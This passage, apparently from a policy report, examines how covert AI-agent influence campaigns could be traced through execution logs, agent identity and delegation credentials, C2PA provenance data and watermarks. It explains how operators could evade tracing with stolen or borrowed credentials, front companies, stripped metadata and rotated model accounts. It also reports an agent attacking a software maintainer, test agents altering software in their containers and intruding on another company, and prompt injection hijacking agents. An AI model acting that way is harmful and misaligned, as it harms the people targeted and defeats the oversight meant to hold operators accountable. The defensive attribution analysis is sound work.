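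Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours. The average is 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 0.1. Another agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours. The average is again 4.2 hours, but the standard deviation is 6.4, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

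Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The irregular agent in the example might have had no human help. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular timing can prove automation, but points out that an agent may also wake when someone mentions it, retry after hitting a posting limit, or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them, even though many acted less than a minute apart. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to do by hand. That analysis counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments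 out because agents may write them in reaction to others, so it does not directly refute Li's figures. It does show that irregular timing is poor evidence of human involvement.

Li's main check on the method is also unconvincing. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators returned, and treats both as support for the method. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous with which to test the classification.

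The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many agents people were directing. Shambaugh cites it as the share of Moltbook activity that came from people posing as bots. This goes further than Li's classification, because an agent that someone occasionally prompts is still an agent.

Posting rhythm can at best suggest whether someone intervened while an agent was running. An agent that posts exactly every four hours may be following a standing instruction from a political party, and an execution log would show that instruction. Moltbook's database was more useful for finding the people involved. Li reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found it unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. But the same security failure allowed outsiders to post as any agent, so a link between an agent and an account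 did not prove who had written a particular post.

### When the operator is hostile

A firm that runs a covert campaign has little reason to keep an honest log, let alone deposit the log's hashes with a third party. Reid and colleagues do not examine people who break the agreed rules. A legal duty to keep logs would do little to make such a firm truthful. This is a decisive objection to relying on logs that the operator volunteers, but it is weaker when investigators get the records some other way.

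Police may seize the machines that ran the agent and find its files. A firm can turn off its audit log, but an agent that maintains a persona for months has to store its instructions and memories somewhere. The network that Anthropic linked to MEK, for instance, used long-term memory files to keep producing content. Nobody prepares such files for an auditor, so they may include details that a formal log would leave out. But the operator can easily edit or wipe them. If the agent used a hosted model, investigators can compare the files with the prompts in the provider's account records, which the operator cannot change.

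Sometimes another company runs the agents and keeps the logs. Its customers may be unable to alter those logs, which could help identify people other than the operator. For example, if a client logs in to a platform like the one BBS sold and chooses the targets, the server may record both actions. But if the company running the service is part of the deception, its logs are no more trustworthy than the marketing firm's.

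Negligent operators often have a reason to preserve a log, because it may show that they did not order the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator would have been much easier to believe if an outside service had stored the complete message history from the start.

The owner of a hijacked agent has an even stronger reason. If a rival plants instructions in a reply that one of the 600 accounts reads, the log should contain that reply, followed by an action that the firm's own instructions do not explain.

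A guilty operator could also fake this sequence by planting the reply and then blaming a hijacker. Blaming the agent would be even easier. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation, quotes Esteban Ponce de León of the research group DFRLab, who warns that agents can give people a "deniability shield" when audiences mistake human-directed posts for autonomous behaviour. To test a claim of hijacking, investigators would need to use records outside the operator's control to find out who posted the reply.

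## Agent identifiers and proof of delegated authority

An agent identifier is a persistent, checkable label for one agent, or for one running copy of it. A website can record the identifier whenever the agent does something there, whereas an execution log stays with the operator unless someone obtains it. A delegation credential adds a signed statement that a named party authorised the agent to do certain things for a certain time. If the 600 accounts in the invented campaign carried such credentials, Facebook's own records would show who each agent claimed had authorised it.

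### What the label identifies

Some labels are too broad for attribution. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built from the same release of a model share its version tag and the hash of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Facebook could use these labels to learn which model the 600 accounts used, but not to distinguish the accounts from a bakery's customer-service agent running on the same model.

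*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it for users). Later that year, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for individual running copies, called instances. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

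Each ID in their scheme consists of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as past incidents or the IDs of related instances. To show why links between instances matter, Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells one instance to run a personalised influence campaign. That instance creates many descendants, each aimed at one person. If every descendant's ID links to the ancestor's, an investigator who finds one descendant can trace it to the user's original instance. In the invented campaign, the IDs of run 377 and the other agents would all link to run 001, the coordinator. These links would be much stronger evidence that the 600 accounts were connected than shared articles or posting times, even if nobody could find out who controlled run 001.

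An operator can easily break these links by copying text by hand from one session into another. A deployer can record the link when its own software creates a new instance, but to detect manual copying it might have to compare what the same user typed into different sessions. Chan and colleagues think only high-stakes uses might justify doing so.

The ID also doesn't have to name the user. Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, and that a deployer might instead keep a private database linking IDs to accounts. An investigator would then still need the account record, which may not identify the right person if a key was stolen or an account was shared. But the investigator would already know which company to ask and about which session, which is what a canary search tries to find out.

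Someone who receives an ID needs to know that it is genuine. An attacker might alter the ID in transit, invent one and claim that a trusted company issued it, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest existing defences: encrypted connections to prevent alteration, digital signatures to guard against invented IDs, and provenance standards to bind an ID to a particular output. These defences don't guarantee that the issuer is honest.

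### Linking an agent to a person

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build the user into the credential. They extend OpenID Connect, a login standard that lets one website rely on another company, such as Google, to confirm who a user is. That company is the identity provider. The scheme works in four steps:

1. The user logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small data file) about the user.
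2. The user registers the agent, which gets its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the delegation token to a website, which checks it against the provider's records before granting access.

The website can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the user the agent represents, and check whether that user permitted the action.

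How well the credential identifies the user depends on what the identity provider checked. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, a company staff account or a stronger form of digital identity. A throwaway email address would therefore satisfy the protocol but would give an investigator little more than the platform's registration records already contain.

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a wider survey of the problem, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). The survey explains that agents now often act under the user's own login, so websites record the agent's actions as the user's. The remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token that identifies both the user and the agent.

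Existing systems produce this confusion because their designers expected human users. *AI Identity* (2026), a standards review, explains that OAuth 2.0, the usual method for giving one application limited access to another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once. But an agent may act hours after the user consents and call several services in turn. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with broad powers, and either choice makes the record less useful.

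### Following one credential to a sub-agent

Suppose the marketing firm gives up its fake personas and runs its agents openly, on a platform that accepts declared agents. "dk", the employee whose login appeared in the seized log, authorises run 001 to manage comments for a working day. At 11:41 run 001 passes some of the work to run 377. The two tokens might contain the following:

| Field | Token for run 001 | Token for run 377 |
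|---|---|---|
| Issuer ("iss") | login.firm.example | login.firm.example |
| Website it is for ("aud") | platform.example | platform.example |
| User ("sub") | dk | dk |
| Agent ("act") | Run 001 | Run 377, acting for run 001 |
| Permissions ("scope") | Read comments, post comments, edit the page | Post comments |
| Issued ("iat") | 09:00 | 11:41 |
| Expires ("exp") | 17:00 | 12:41 |
| Signature | Made with the issuer's private key | Made with the issuer's private key |

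The issuer keeps its private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, and changing any field makes the check fail.

The issuer's server writes the second token. Run 001 sends its own token to the server and asks for a narrower one, using a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The server keeps "dk" as the user, names run 377 as the agent, and nests run 001 inside the "act" field as the previous link in the chain. It should refuse to grant any permission that run 001 does not have.

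When run 377 posts a comment at 11:45, the platform checks the signature and confirms that the token is for this website, has not expired and permits comments. The platform can then log the comment with the user "dk", the agent run 377, the intermediate agent run 001 and the issuer. If run 377 had used dk's password, the platform would have logged only a comment from "dk".

This log is an improvement for an investigator because it separates the employee's own comments from the agents' comments, shows which copy posted each agent comment, and sits on a computer that the firm does not control. But the token proves only that "dk" allowed comments, not that "dk" ordered a particular comment. In the seized log, run 214 accused a journalist of taking bribes without being told to, while run 377 did so on dk's orders, yet both posts would carry the same permission to comment.

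The investigator would also have to find out who "dk" is. In this example the firm's server issued the token, so the firm decides whom the label refers to and whether to tell anyone. An independent identity provider would provide more reliable evidence if it had checked the employee's identity. The client appears in neither token because it never authorised an agent.

Investigators who combine logs from several platforms could mistake agents for people if they mix up competing token formats. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect login standard, gives a sample token for an email assistant. The token includes the model, its provider, the purpose of the delegation and an expiry 24 hours after issue. Its "sub" field identifies the agent and a separate field identifies the user, but the on-behalf-of token identifies the user in "sub".

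Cancelling a credential is harder than issuing one. If "dk" withdrew permission at noon, a platform that relied on the expiry time might accept comments from run 377 until 12:41. The delay can be longer with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent create a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. South sees no clear, immediate way to cancel tokens passed down such a chain, and suggests also limiting how many actions each token allows. Investigators may also have no central record of these tokens. Under Token Exchange, the issuer's server handles every request for a sub-agent's token and can keep a list of them, but it would have no record of tokens that agents made for one another.

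### Signed web requests

A simpler scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, identifies the service behind automated traffic but not the user. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request to a website and includes that address, which the website uses to fetch the keys and check the signature. The website can then block or limit all requests that include that address, much as it would with an IP address.

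The address is harder to fake than the name a browser or bot normally gives for itself, which anyone can copy. Some commercial agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, already use this kind of signature, so a website could at least tell which company to contact about them.

However, a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it reveals nothing about who operates the agent or whether it is benign. An operator can abandon one address and set up another, and the draft includes no measures against this because it "targets honest clients". It also advises against tying a key to an individual and suggests labels such as "news-aggregator-bot". If the marketing firm signed its requests, the platform would learn a web address, and investigators would still have to find out who had registered and paid for it.

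The draft leaves delegation to later work. In one of its examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request from Alice's agent, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, so a series of valid signatures does not prove delegated authority.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents publish a description of their identity, purpose and expected request rate. This could give investigators a contact, but the operator writes the description. Another draft, Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), proposes a way for websites to separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a specific sender. A platform using this system could limit agents' traffic while learning almost nothing that would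 help attribute it.

### How the proposals compare

The table includes the version tag and model hash because developers already have them, although neither was meant to identify an individual agent.

| Proposal | Who issues it | What it identifies | Who can connect it to a person | How to cancel it | If the agent carries none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tag or model hash | The model's developer | A model or release | Nobody | Not applicable | Other evidence may still reveal the model |
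| Instance ID (Chan and colleagues) | The company that runs the agent | One running copy | That company, through its account records | Not specified, though a website can block the ID | The website may limit what the agent can do |
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | The user, relying on an identity provider | A person, an agent and the link between them | The identity provider | Expiry time or a revocation address | The website cannot verify the agent's authority |
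| On-behalf-of token (South) | An authorisation server | A user and the agent acting for that user | Whoever runs the server | Possible, but may reach sub-agents late | The website may record the action as the user's own |
| Signed web request (Meunier and Major) | The operator, which publishes its own keys | A web address, usually for a service | Nobody, from the signature alone | The operator removes the key, and websites notice at their next refresh | The website learns nothing about the sender |

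None of the schemes that name a user has become a common standard. The OpenID Foundation's survey is a white paper, and OIDC-A is still a proposal. Web Bot Auth is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it and intends to make it a standard, but its 1 September 2026 version is still a draft that expires in March 2027. The anonymous alternative is an individual draft from July 2026.

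The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should last longer than one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. In mid-November the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and a draft project description had yet to appear. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.)

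The NIST project is mainly for organisations that want to manage their own agents. These organisations can block unregistered agents from their systems, but a social network has no such power over agents on its users' computers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on the comments it received, acknowledges that consumer services have little or no control over an agent's identity. If users share their passwords with agents, these services may struggle to tell the agents from people.

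Few deployed agents appear to carry a credential that a stranger could use to trace them to a person. In April 2026 *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with an explicit chain of delegation that a recipient could verify cryptographically. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but South found that these work together only to a limited extent. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature, but many of those requests come from people, so this is a poor measure of agents' behaviour.

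### Would identifiers expose a hostile agent?

The argument for using identifiers against influence campaigns is that they connect agents to the people responsible for them, and websites can refuse agents without identifiers. Hostile operators would then have to reveal who they are or stay off those websites.

Identifiers help with tracing only to a limited extent, because some lead only to a web address and others to an account that nobody checked. South warns that one common way of registering agents' software lets anyone obtain credentials without any link to a real developer or organisation. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes scam phone calls through sub-agents, where police follow the IDs from a telephone company's records to the user. They concede that police might manage this with IP addresses and warrants, so the IDs might only save time. Saving time could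 still matter a great deal if the main obstacle is the number of separate investigations, as Chocron and colleagues believe.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that a service that expects only agents could require an ID before any interaction, but that this may be more difficult for services with other users. A social network could require credentials from software that connects through its programming interface. But an agent can also control an ordinary browser, clicking the same buttons as a person. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's.

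The argument fails mainly because an influence agent poses as a person. An account that claims to belong to a retired teacher would ruin its disguise by presenting an agent's credential. If Facebook required every agent to carry one, the 600 accounts would claim not to be agents. Facebook could not treat the missing credential as evidence against them, because real retired teachers would not have one either.

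Even if every honest agent identified itself, a platform would have almost as many accounts to search for a campaign's agents. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to honest agents and 600 to a campaign. The campaign makes up 0.060% of all accounts. If the platform set aside the honest agents' accounts, the campaign would make up 0.061% of the rest.

Identifiers become much more useful after a detector has narrowed down the accounts to investigate. Suppose the platform flags 5,000 accounts for automated behaviour: 4,000 honest agents, 400 people flagged by mistake, and all 600 campaign accounts. The campaign makes up only 12% of these. If the honest agents all carry valid identifiers and the platform sets them aside, the campaign's share of the remaining accounts rises to 60%. If only half carry them, it rises to 20%. Investigators can then spend more of their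 time on the campaign, although the identifiers do not reveal who runs it.

This benefit also depends on operators of honest agents having little reason to disguise them. If websites block every declared agent, even a harmless shopping assistant gets better access by passing as its user, so honest agents stay mixed in with hostile ones. Platforms that want identifiers to be informative therefore need to offer declared agents something in return, such as reliable access or higher limits.

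### Restrictions and penalties for unidentified agents

A website can restrict accounts without knowing who controls them. Chan and colleagues suggest rate limits that still let people use a service but reduce the damage an unidentified agent can do. They also suggest asking anyone who fails a CAPTCHA for an ID, but only as an interim measure, because software is getting better at passing these tests.

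Such limits can make a campaign more expensive. Suppose the marketing firm wants its 600 accounts to post 30,000 comments a day, or 50 each. If the platform allowed only five a day from accounts with neither an agent identifier nor proof of a human owner, the firm would need 6,000 accounts. Every extra account would also give the firm another chance to make a mistake that links accounts.

The firm could get around the limit by paying people to prove they are human and then hand their accounts to agents. South and colleagues would let agents into spaces for verified people, provided that each agent is linked to a verified human principal. This would admit useful assistants, but the platform would still need to detect when an agent was secretly running a verified person's account.

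The law could also penalise people who deploy agents without identification. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would own. Each company would have a unique digital certificate, and its managing AI could give subordinate AIs limited permission to use it. Any action that carried the certificate would be traceable to the owners. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

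The certificate scheme works better for contracts than for tracing propaganda. An agent's action legally counts as the company's only if the company's certificate accompanies it, so a business partner would insist on seeing the certificate. Nobody reading a comment under a newspaper's post would ask for one. A company that wanted to deny responsibility for the comment could therefore leave the certificate off, unless a separate law required agents to identify themselves when they contact the public.

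That separate duty might help after investigators had found the operator by other means, because a prosecutor could probably prove that an agent lacked an identifier more easily than that its operator meant to deceive voters. But the threat of a penalty would not help investigators find the operator, and it would deter a foreign operator much less than a domestic company with assets and customers to lose.

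### When the harm is accidental

The case for identifiers is stronger when the operator has not tried to hide. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products but starts flooding forums with spam after a malfunction. Each forum could block it separately, but none would know the others had the same problem. If the agent presented the same ID everywhere, the company running it could connect the complaints, shut it down and tell its user.

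An identifier might also have helped Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked on its blog. Shambaugh could see the agent's name and public account, but not who operated it. If the agent had carried a credential from an independent provider, Shambaugh could have asked the provider to pass an urgent complaint to the operator without learning the operator's name. This would not have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, but someone who could stop the agent would have heard about it sooner.

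If OpenAI's network had automatically signed everything its test agents sent out, Hugging Face might have known at once whom to call about the intrusion. The signature would have had to come from a part of the network that the agents could not alter or bypass, since some of them were already replacing software inside their own containers.

A credential can also make it harder for a company to disown its agent. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website's chatbot had given. The adjudicator rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. When an agent acts on someone else's website, its connection to a company may be much less obvious, and a signed delegation would provide evidence of that connection.

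### Stolen, borrowed and front identities

A valid credential can lead to the wrong person. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, and NIST warns that developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copied run 377's token before it expired could post comments that the platform would record under "dk". One remedy is to make the agent prove, with each request, that it also holds a private key stored only on its machine. This stops someone who has only the token, but not an intruder who controls the machine.

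Web Bot Auth has a similar weakness because it has no message for telling websites that a key has been stolen. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but a website that saved the old list will accept the thief's signatures until it fetches a new one. An investigator should therefore compare the time of a suspicious post with the time the owner removed the key and, if possible, the time of the theft. Chan and colleagues fear that people who rely too much on IDs will accuse innocent users who cannot explain the flaw in the system, and advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

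Owners may also lend their identities willingly. Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate because the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. This would probably deter a business that uses one ID for years, but not a student who accepts $50 to authorise a stranger's agent and doesn't plan to use the ID again. Every signature in the chain would be valid, and the credential would name the student. Investigators could still learn something by asking who had paid the student.

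A front company makes the same trick more durable. The local employees of the research centre in "Dark Clark" seem not to have known who they were working for. A centre like that could register its own web address, sign its agents' requests and issue tokens in the names of real employees. A platform that checked the credentials would find nothing wrong. The employees could truthfully confirm that they had authorised the agents without knowing who had wanted the campaign.

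## Provenance data and watermarks in content

The pictures and comments an agent posts may carry marks that connect them to an AI company, even when the agent poses as a voter and presents no credential. Provenance data is a signed record attached to a file. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to a picture's pixels or a regularity in a comment's wording. Unlike canaries, which are placed in a model's input, these marks are part of its output. The company that runs the model usually adds them, so they do not depend on the operator's cooperation.

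### How a C2PA manifest works

The leading standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls each signed record a manifest. Suppose the marketing firm in the invented campaign uses a hosted image generator to fake a photograph of Candidate A accepting cash. Following C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the generator's software would build the manifest roughly like this:

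1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. At least one must describe how the file began, for example that an AI model created it. Others can list edits or the pictures that went into it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and includes it as another assertion, so that the manifest fits only this file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
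4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who owns the key.

Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone later retouches the picture without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, so the file builds up a history.

The signature usually identifies a tool or the company behind it. Since version 2.0, the standard has focused on "machine" identity, which C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* says is typically an application, service or piece of hardware. The certificate on the fake photograph would therefore lead to the image company, not the marketing firm.

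The *Identity Assertion*, an optional extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), can name a person or organisation. This "named actor" endorses a list of the manifest's assertions with a separate signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes software for the standard, describes two ways to support the name. The signer can use their own certificate, or an intermediary can vouch for evidence such as a verified website, a social media account or an official identity document. An identity document could lead an investigator to a person, but a social media account might add nothing to the platform's own records.

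A covert campaign would leave out the identity assertion or have a front company sign it, so the client would not appear. The extension is more useful to honest publishers, since a newspaper that signs its photographs can prove which ones it published.

### Intact and missing manifests

If the manifest on the fake photograph were intact, an investigator could use it as follows:

| Part of the manifest | Content | Use in tracing |
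|---|---|---|
| Origin | An AI model created the picture | Evidence that it is not a camera photograph |
| Signer | The image company | Shows whose customer records to request |
| Time | 10:42 | Narrows the search of those records |
| Source picture | A press photograph of the candidate | May connect other fakes based on the same photograph |
| Identity assertion | None | None |

The image company could then look for the customer who generated this exact file at 10:42, which is a much smaller search than comparing thousands of sessions. The search would work only if the company still had the records.

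A valid manifest does not show that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a 2026 critique of the standard, distinguishes a file's history from whether its content represents real events. The firm could hire an actor, stage the handover of cash and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The manifest would correctly record that the picture came from a camera, even though the event it appears to show never happened.

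A missing manifest is almost useless as evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove provenance data. The firm may have removed the manifest, the platform may have removed it automatically, or the picture may never have had one. An investigator should ask the platform whether it kept the original upload, which may still contain a manifest.

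### Watermarks in pictures, sound and text

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Some methods add the pattern to a finished picture, while others build it in during generation, for example by choosing the random noise from which an image model starts. Video watermarks mark the frames, and audio watermarks make similar small changes to the sound.

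OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both C2PA data and SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, on images. OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio in July 2026 and extended its marking to text in the EU in October.

Plain text has no pixels or metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey". The model normally chooses between them at random, but with the watermark the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the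 choices match it.

A watermark is weaker when the model has less choice over its words. It has little choice when giving a sum or the title of a famous book, because there is only one right answer. The mark is also weak if Claude only corrects someone's spelling, because nearly all the words remain that person's. A translation carries the full mark, even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

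### Testing one comment and fifty

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a simpler kind of watermark. For each new token, the key and the preceding words divide all possible tokens into two halves, and the model leans towards one half. A writer without the key would pick these favoured tokens about half the time. If a text has *n* tokens and *k* are favoured, the test score is:

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

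This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. In all three rows of the table, 65% of the tokens are favoured.

| Text | Tokens | Favoured | Expected by chance | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long post | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 |
| One comment | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.34 |
| 50 such comments pooled | 1,000 | 650 | 500 | 9.49 |

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked 200-token posts would score this high. About one in eight unmarked comments would match the score in the second row, so testing a single comment is pointless. The pooled result would almost never happen by chance.

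If each of the firm's 600 accounts posts 50 comments a day, one day's output is enough to test every account separately. Finding the same watermark in nearly all of them would tie the network to one company's model. It would not show which customer generated the text, because all customers' text carries the same mark. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Still, investigators would know which company's records to request.

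Pooling can also produce very convincing false positives. Among a million unmarked 20-token comments, about 130,000 would have at least 13 favoured tokens by chance. Pooling 50 of those would give a score of at least 9.49 with no watermark present. Investigators therefore have to choose the accounts for some other reason, such as shared links or timing, before they run the test. They also have to remove duplicates, since 50 copies of a comment provide no more evidence than one. Shared slogans cause a milder form of the same problem.

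A group can score highly even if some of its members did not use the model. If the model wrote only 25 of the 50 comments, the favoured share would fall to 57.5% and *z* to 4.74, which would still look like strong evidence. Even an account that scores highly by itself may belong to a real voter who uses the model to translate.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does not require providers to mark comments this short. It exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words by the estimate that Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Pooling comments therefore works only with providers that mark short text anyway. Anthropic promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to watermark all text from supported models worldwide, although some older models do not apply watermarks reliably under all settings. Anthropic's text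 detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media and researchers.

### What per-customer keys would change

A provider could give each customer a different watermark key, then test suspicious comments against all the keys. With a million customers, a 200-token post with a z-score of 4.24 on the right key would also match about a dozen wrong keys at least as well by chance. Pooling fifty comments would identify the right key. The provider could then connect public comments to an account even after it had deleted the prompts.

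Rotating through accounts would protect an operator only if the provider had a small sample of text. Suppose the firm spread its work evenly over 29 model accounts, as many as the person in Bangladesh used. Fifty comments would contain only about 34 tokens per key, too few to test. But if the provider tested all 600,000 tokens from a day's 30,000 comments against any one of the 29 keys, the expected score would be about 8, even though most of the text would carry the other 28 keys' watermarks.

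Images could carry an account number directly, since twenty binary digits are enough to distinguish more than a million customers. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding information that identifies the user, so that investigators can trace content after someone detects misuse.

Such a mark would identify the customer who generated the content, who may not be the person who posted it. A rival could copy marked sentences from a charity's newsletter into fake accounts and make the charity look responsible. Stolen keys and resellers could also mislead investigators, and if a marketing firm ran the campaign, the mark would identify the firm and not its client. Marks could also expose journalists and activists who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Content from a self-hosted model would carry no mark if the operator had turned the watermark off.

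### How well the marks survive

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 marked images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms on 21 September 2026. After 24 hours, they checked whether the platforms had labelled the files. They also cite an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September 2026 |
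|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The tests used different files, so only Instagram's increase is large enough to be fairly convincing. Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which contained it.

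Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect those companies' own signals. This suggests that watermarks survive ordinary uploading much better than metadata does. But the test was small, and nobody was trying to remove the watermarks.

A platform's label may preserve a clue that the file has lost. Some YouTube descriptions included notes such as "Info from OpenAI", from which an investigator could learn which company to approach. Labels on Instagram and TikTok also show whether the creator disclosed the use of AI or the platform detected it.

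Marks seem to be less common on the content that matters most. In a sample of 500 real posts on political and AI-related subjects, platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that researchers found. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The percentage is approximate because the researchers identified deepfakes by eye, with moderate to substantial agreement between reviewers. It also doesn't measure how often platforms missed a mark, because some files may never have had one.

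Wrong labels are a separate problem. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms said they detect AI content using signatures attached during production. Only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal if their own work had been mislabelled.

Much less is known about how well watermarks resist deliberate removal. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the research, describes attacks that remove image watermarks and finds that researchers have not comprehensively tested methods based on the starting noise. It also calls for common benchmarks, without which developers' success rates cannot be fairly compared.

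The European code requires companies to test their marks against cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and malicious attacks. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and companies can rely on internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. An investigator who finds no watermark therefore has little basis for estimating how likely the detector was to miss one. Finding a watermark is more informative, though someone may have copied it from other content.

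### What labelling laws require

Governments have begun to require these marks, but mostly so that people can recognise AI content. The laws differ in how much they help trace it.

| Rule | In force | Required marks | What the marks can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | AI origin, and often the AI company |
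| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Hidden disclosures in images, audio and video | The company, system, time and item |
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Visible labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata in images, audio and video | The service that made or altered the item |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels, plus metadata in files | The provider's name or code, and the item's number |

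In the EU, the four-month extension for older systems has just ended. Companies that fail to mark content can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The code of practice, a voluntary way to comply, calls for both signed metadata and a watermark in most media, but only a watermark in plain text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata requirements.

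The code encourages companies to include their name, the system's name and the time in the metadata, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Any optional logging must be limited to outputs, and the code contains no general commitment to keep prompts. It therefore helps investigators find the provider but does little to preserve the account records they would then need.

Its detection rules are more useful. Police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get free access to detectors, with no limit on requests. They can download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the content, which would help show later exactly what they tested. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must provide a way to direct a query to the right detector or a shared service.

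The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. Their absence from the list does not exempt these three companies from the Act, and they may still mark their content. For example, Rijsbosch and colleagues found C2PA data in files from xAI's Grok.

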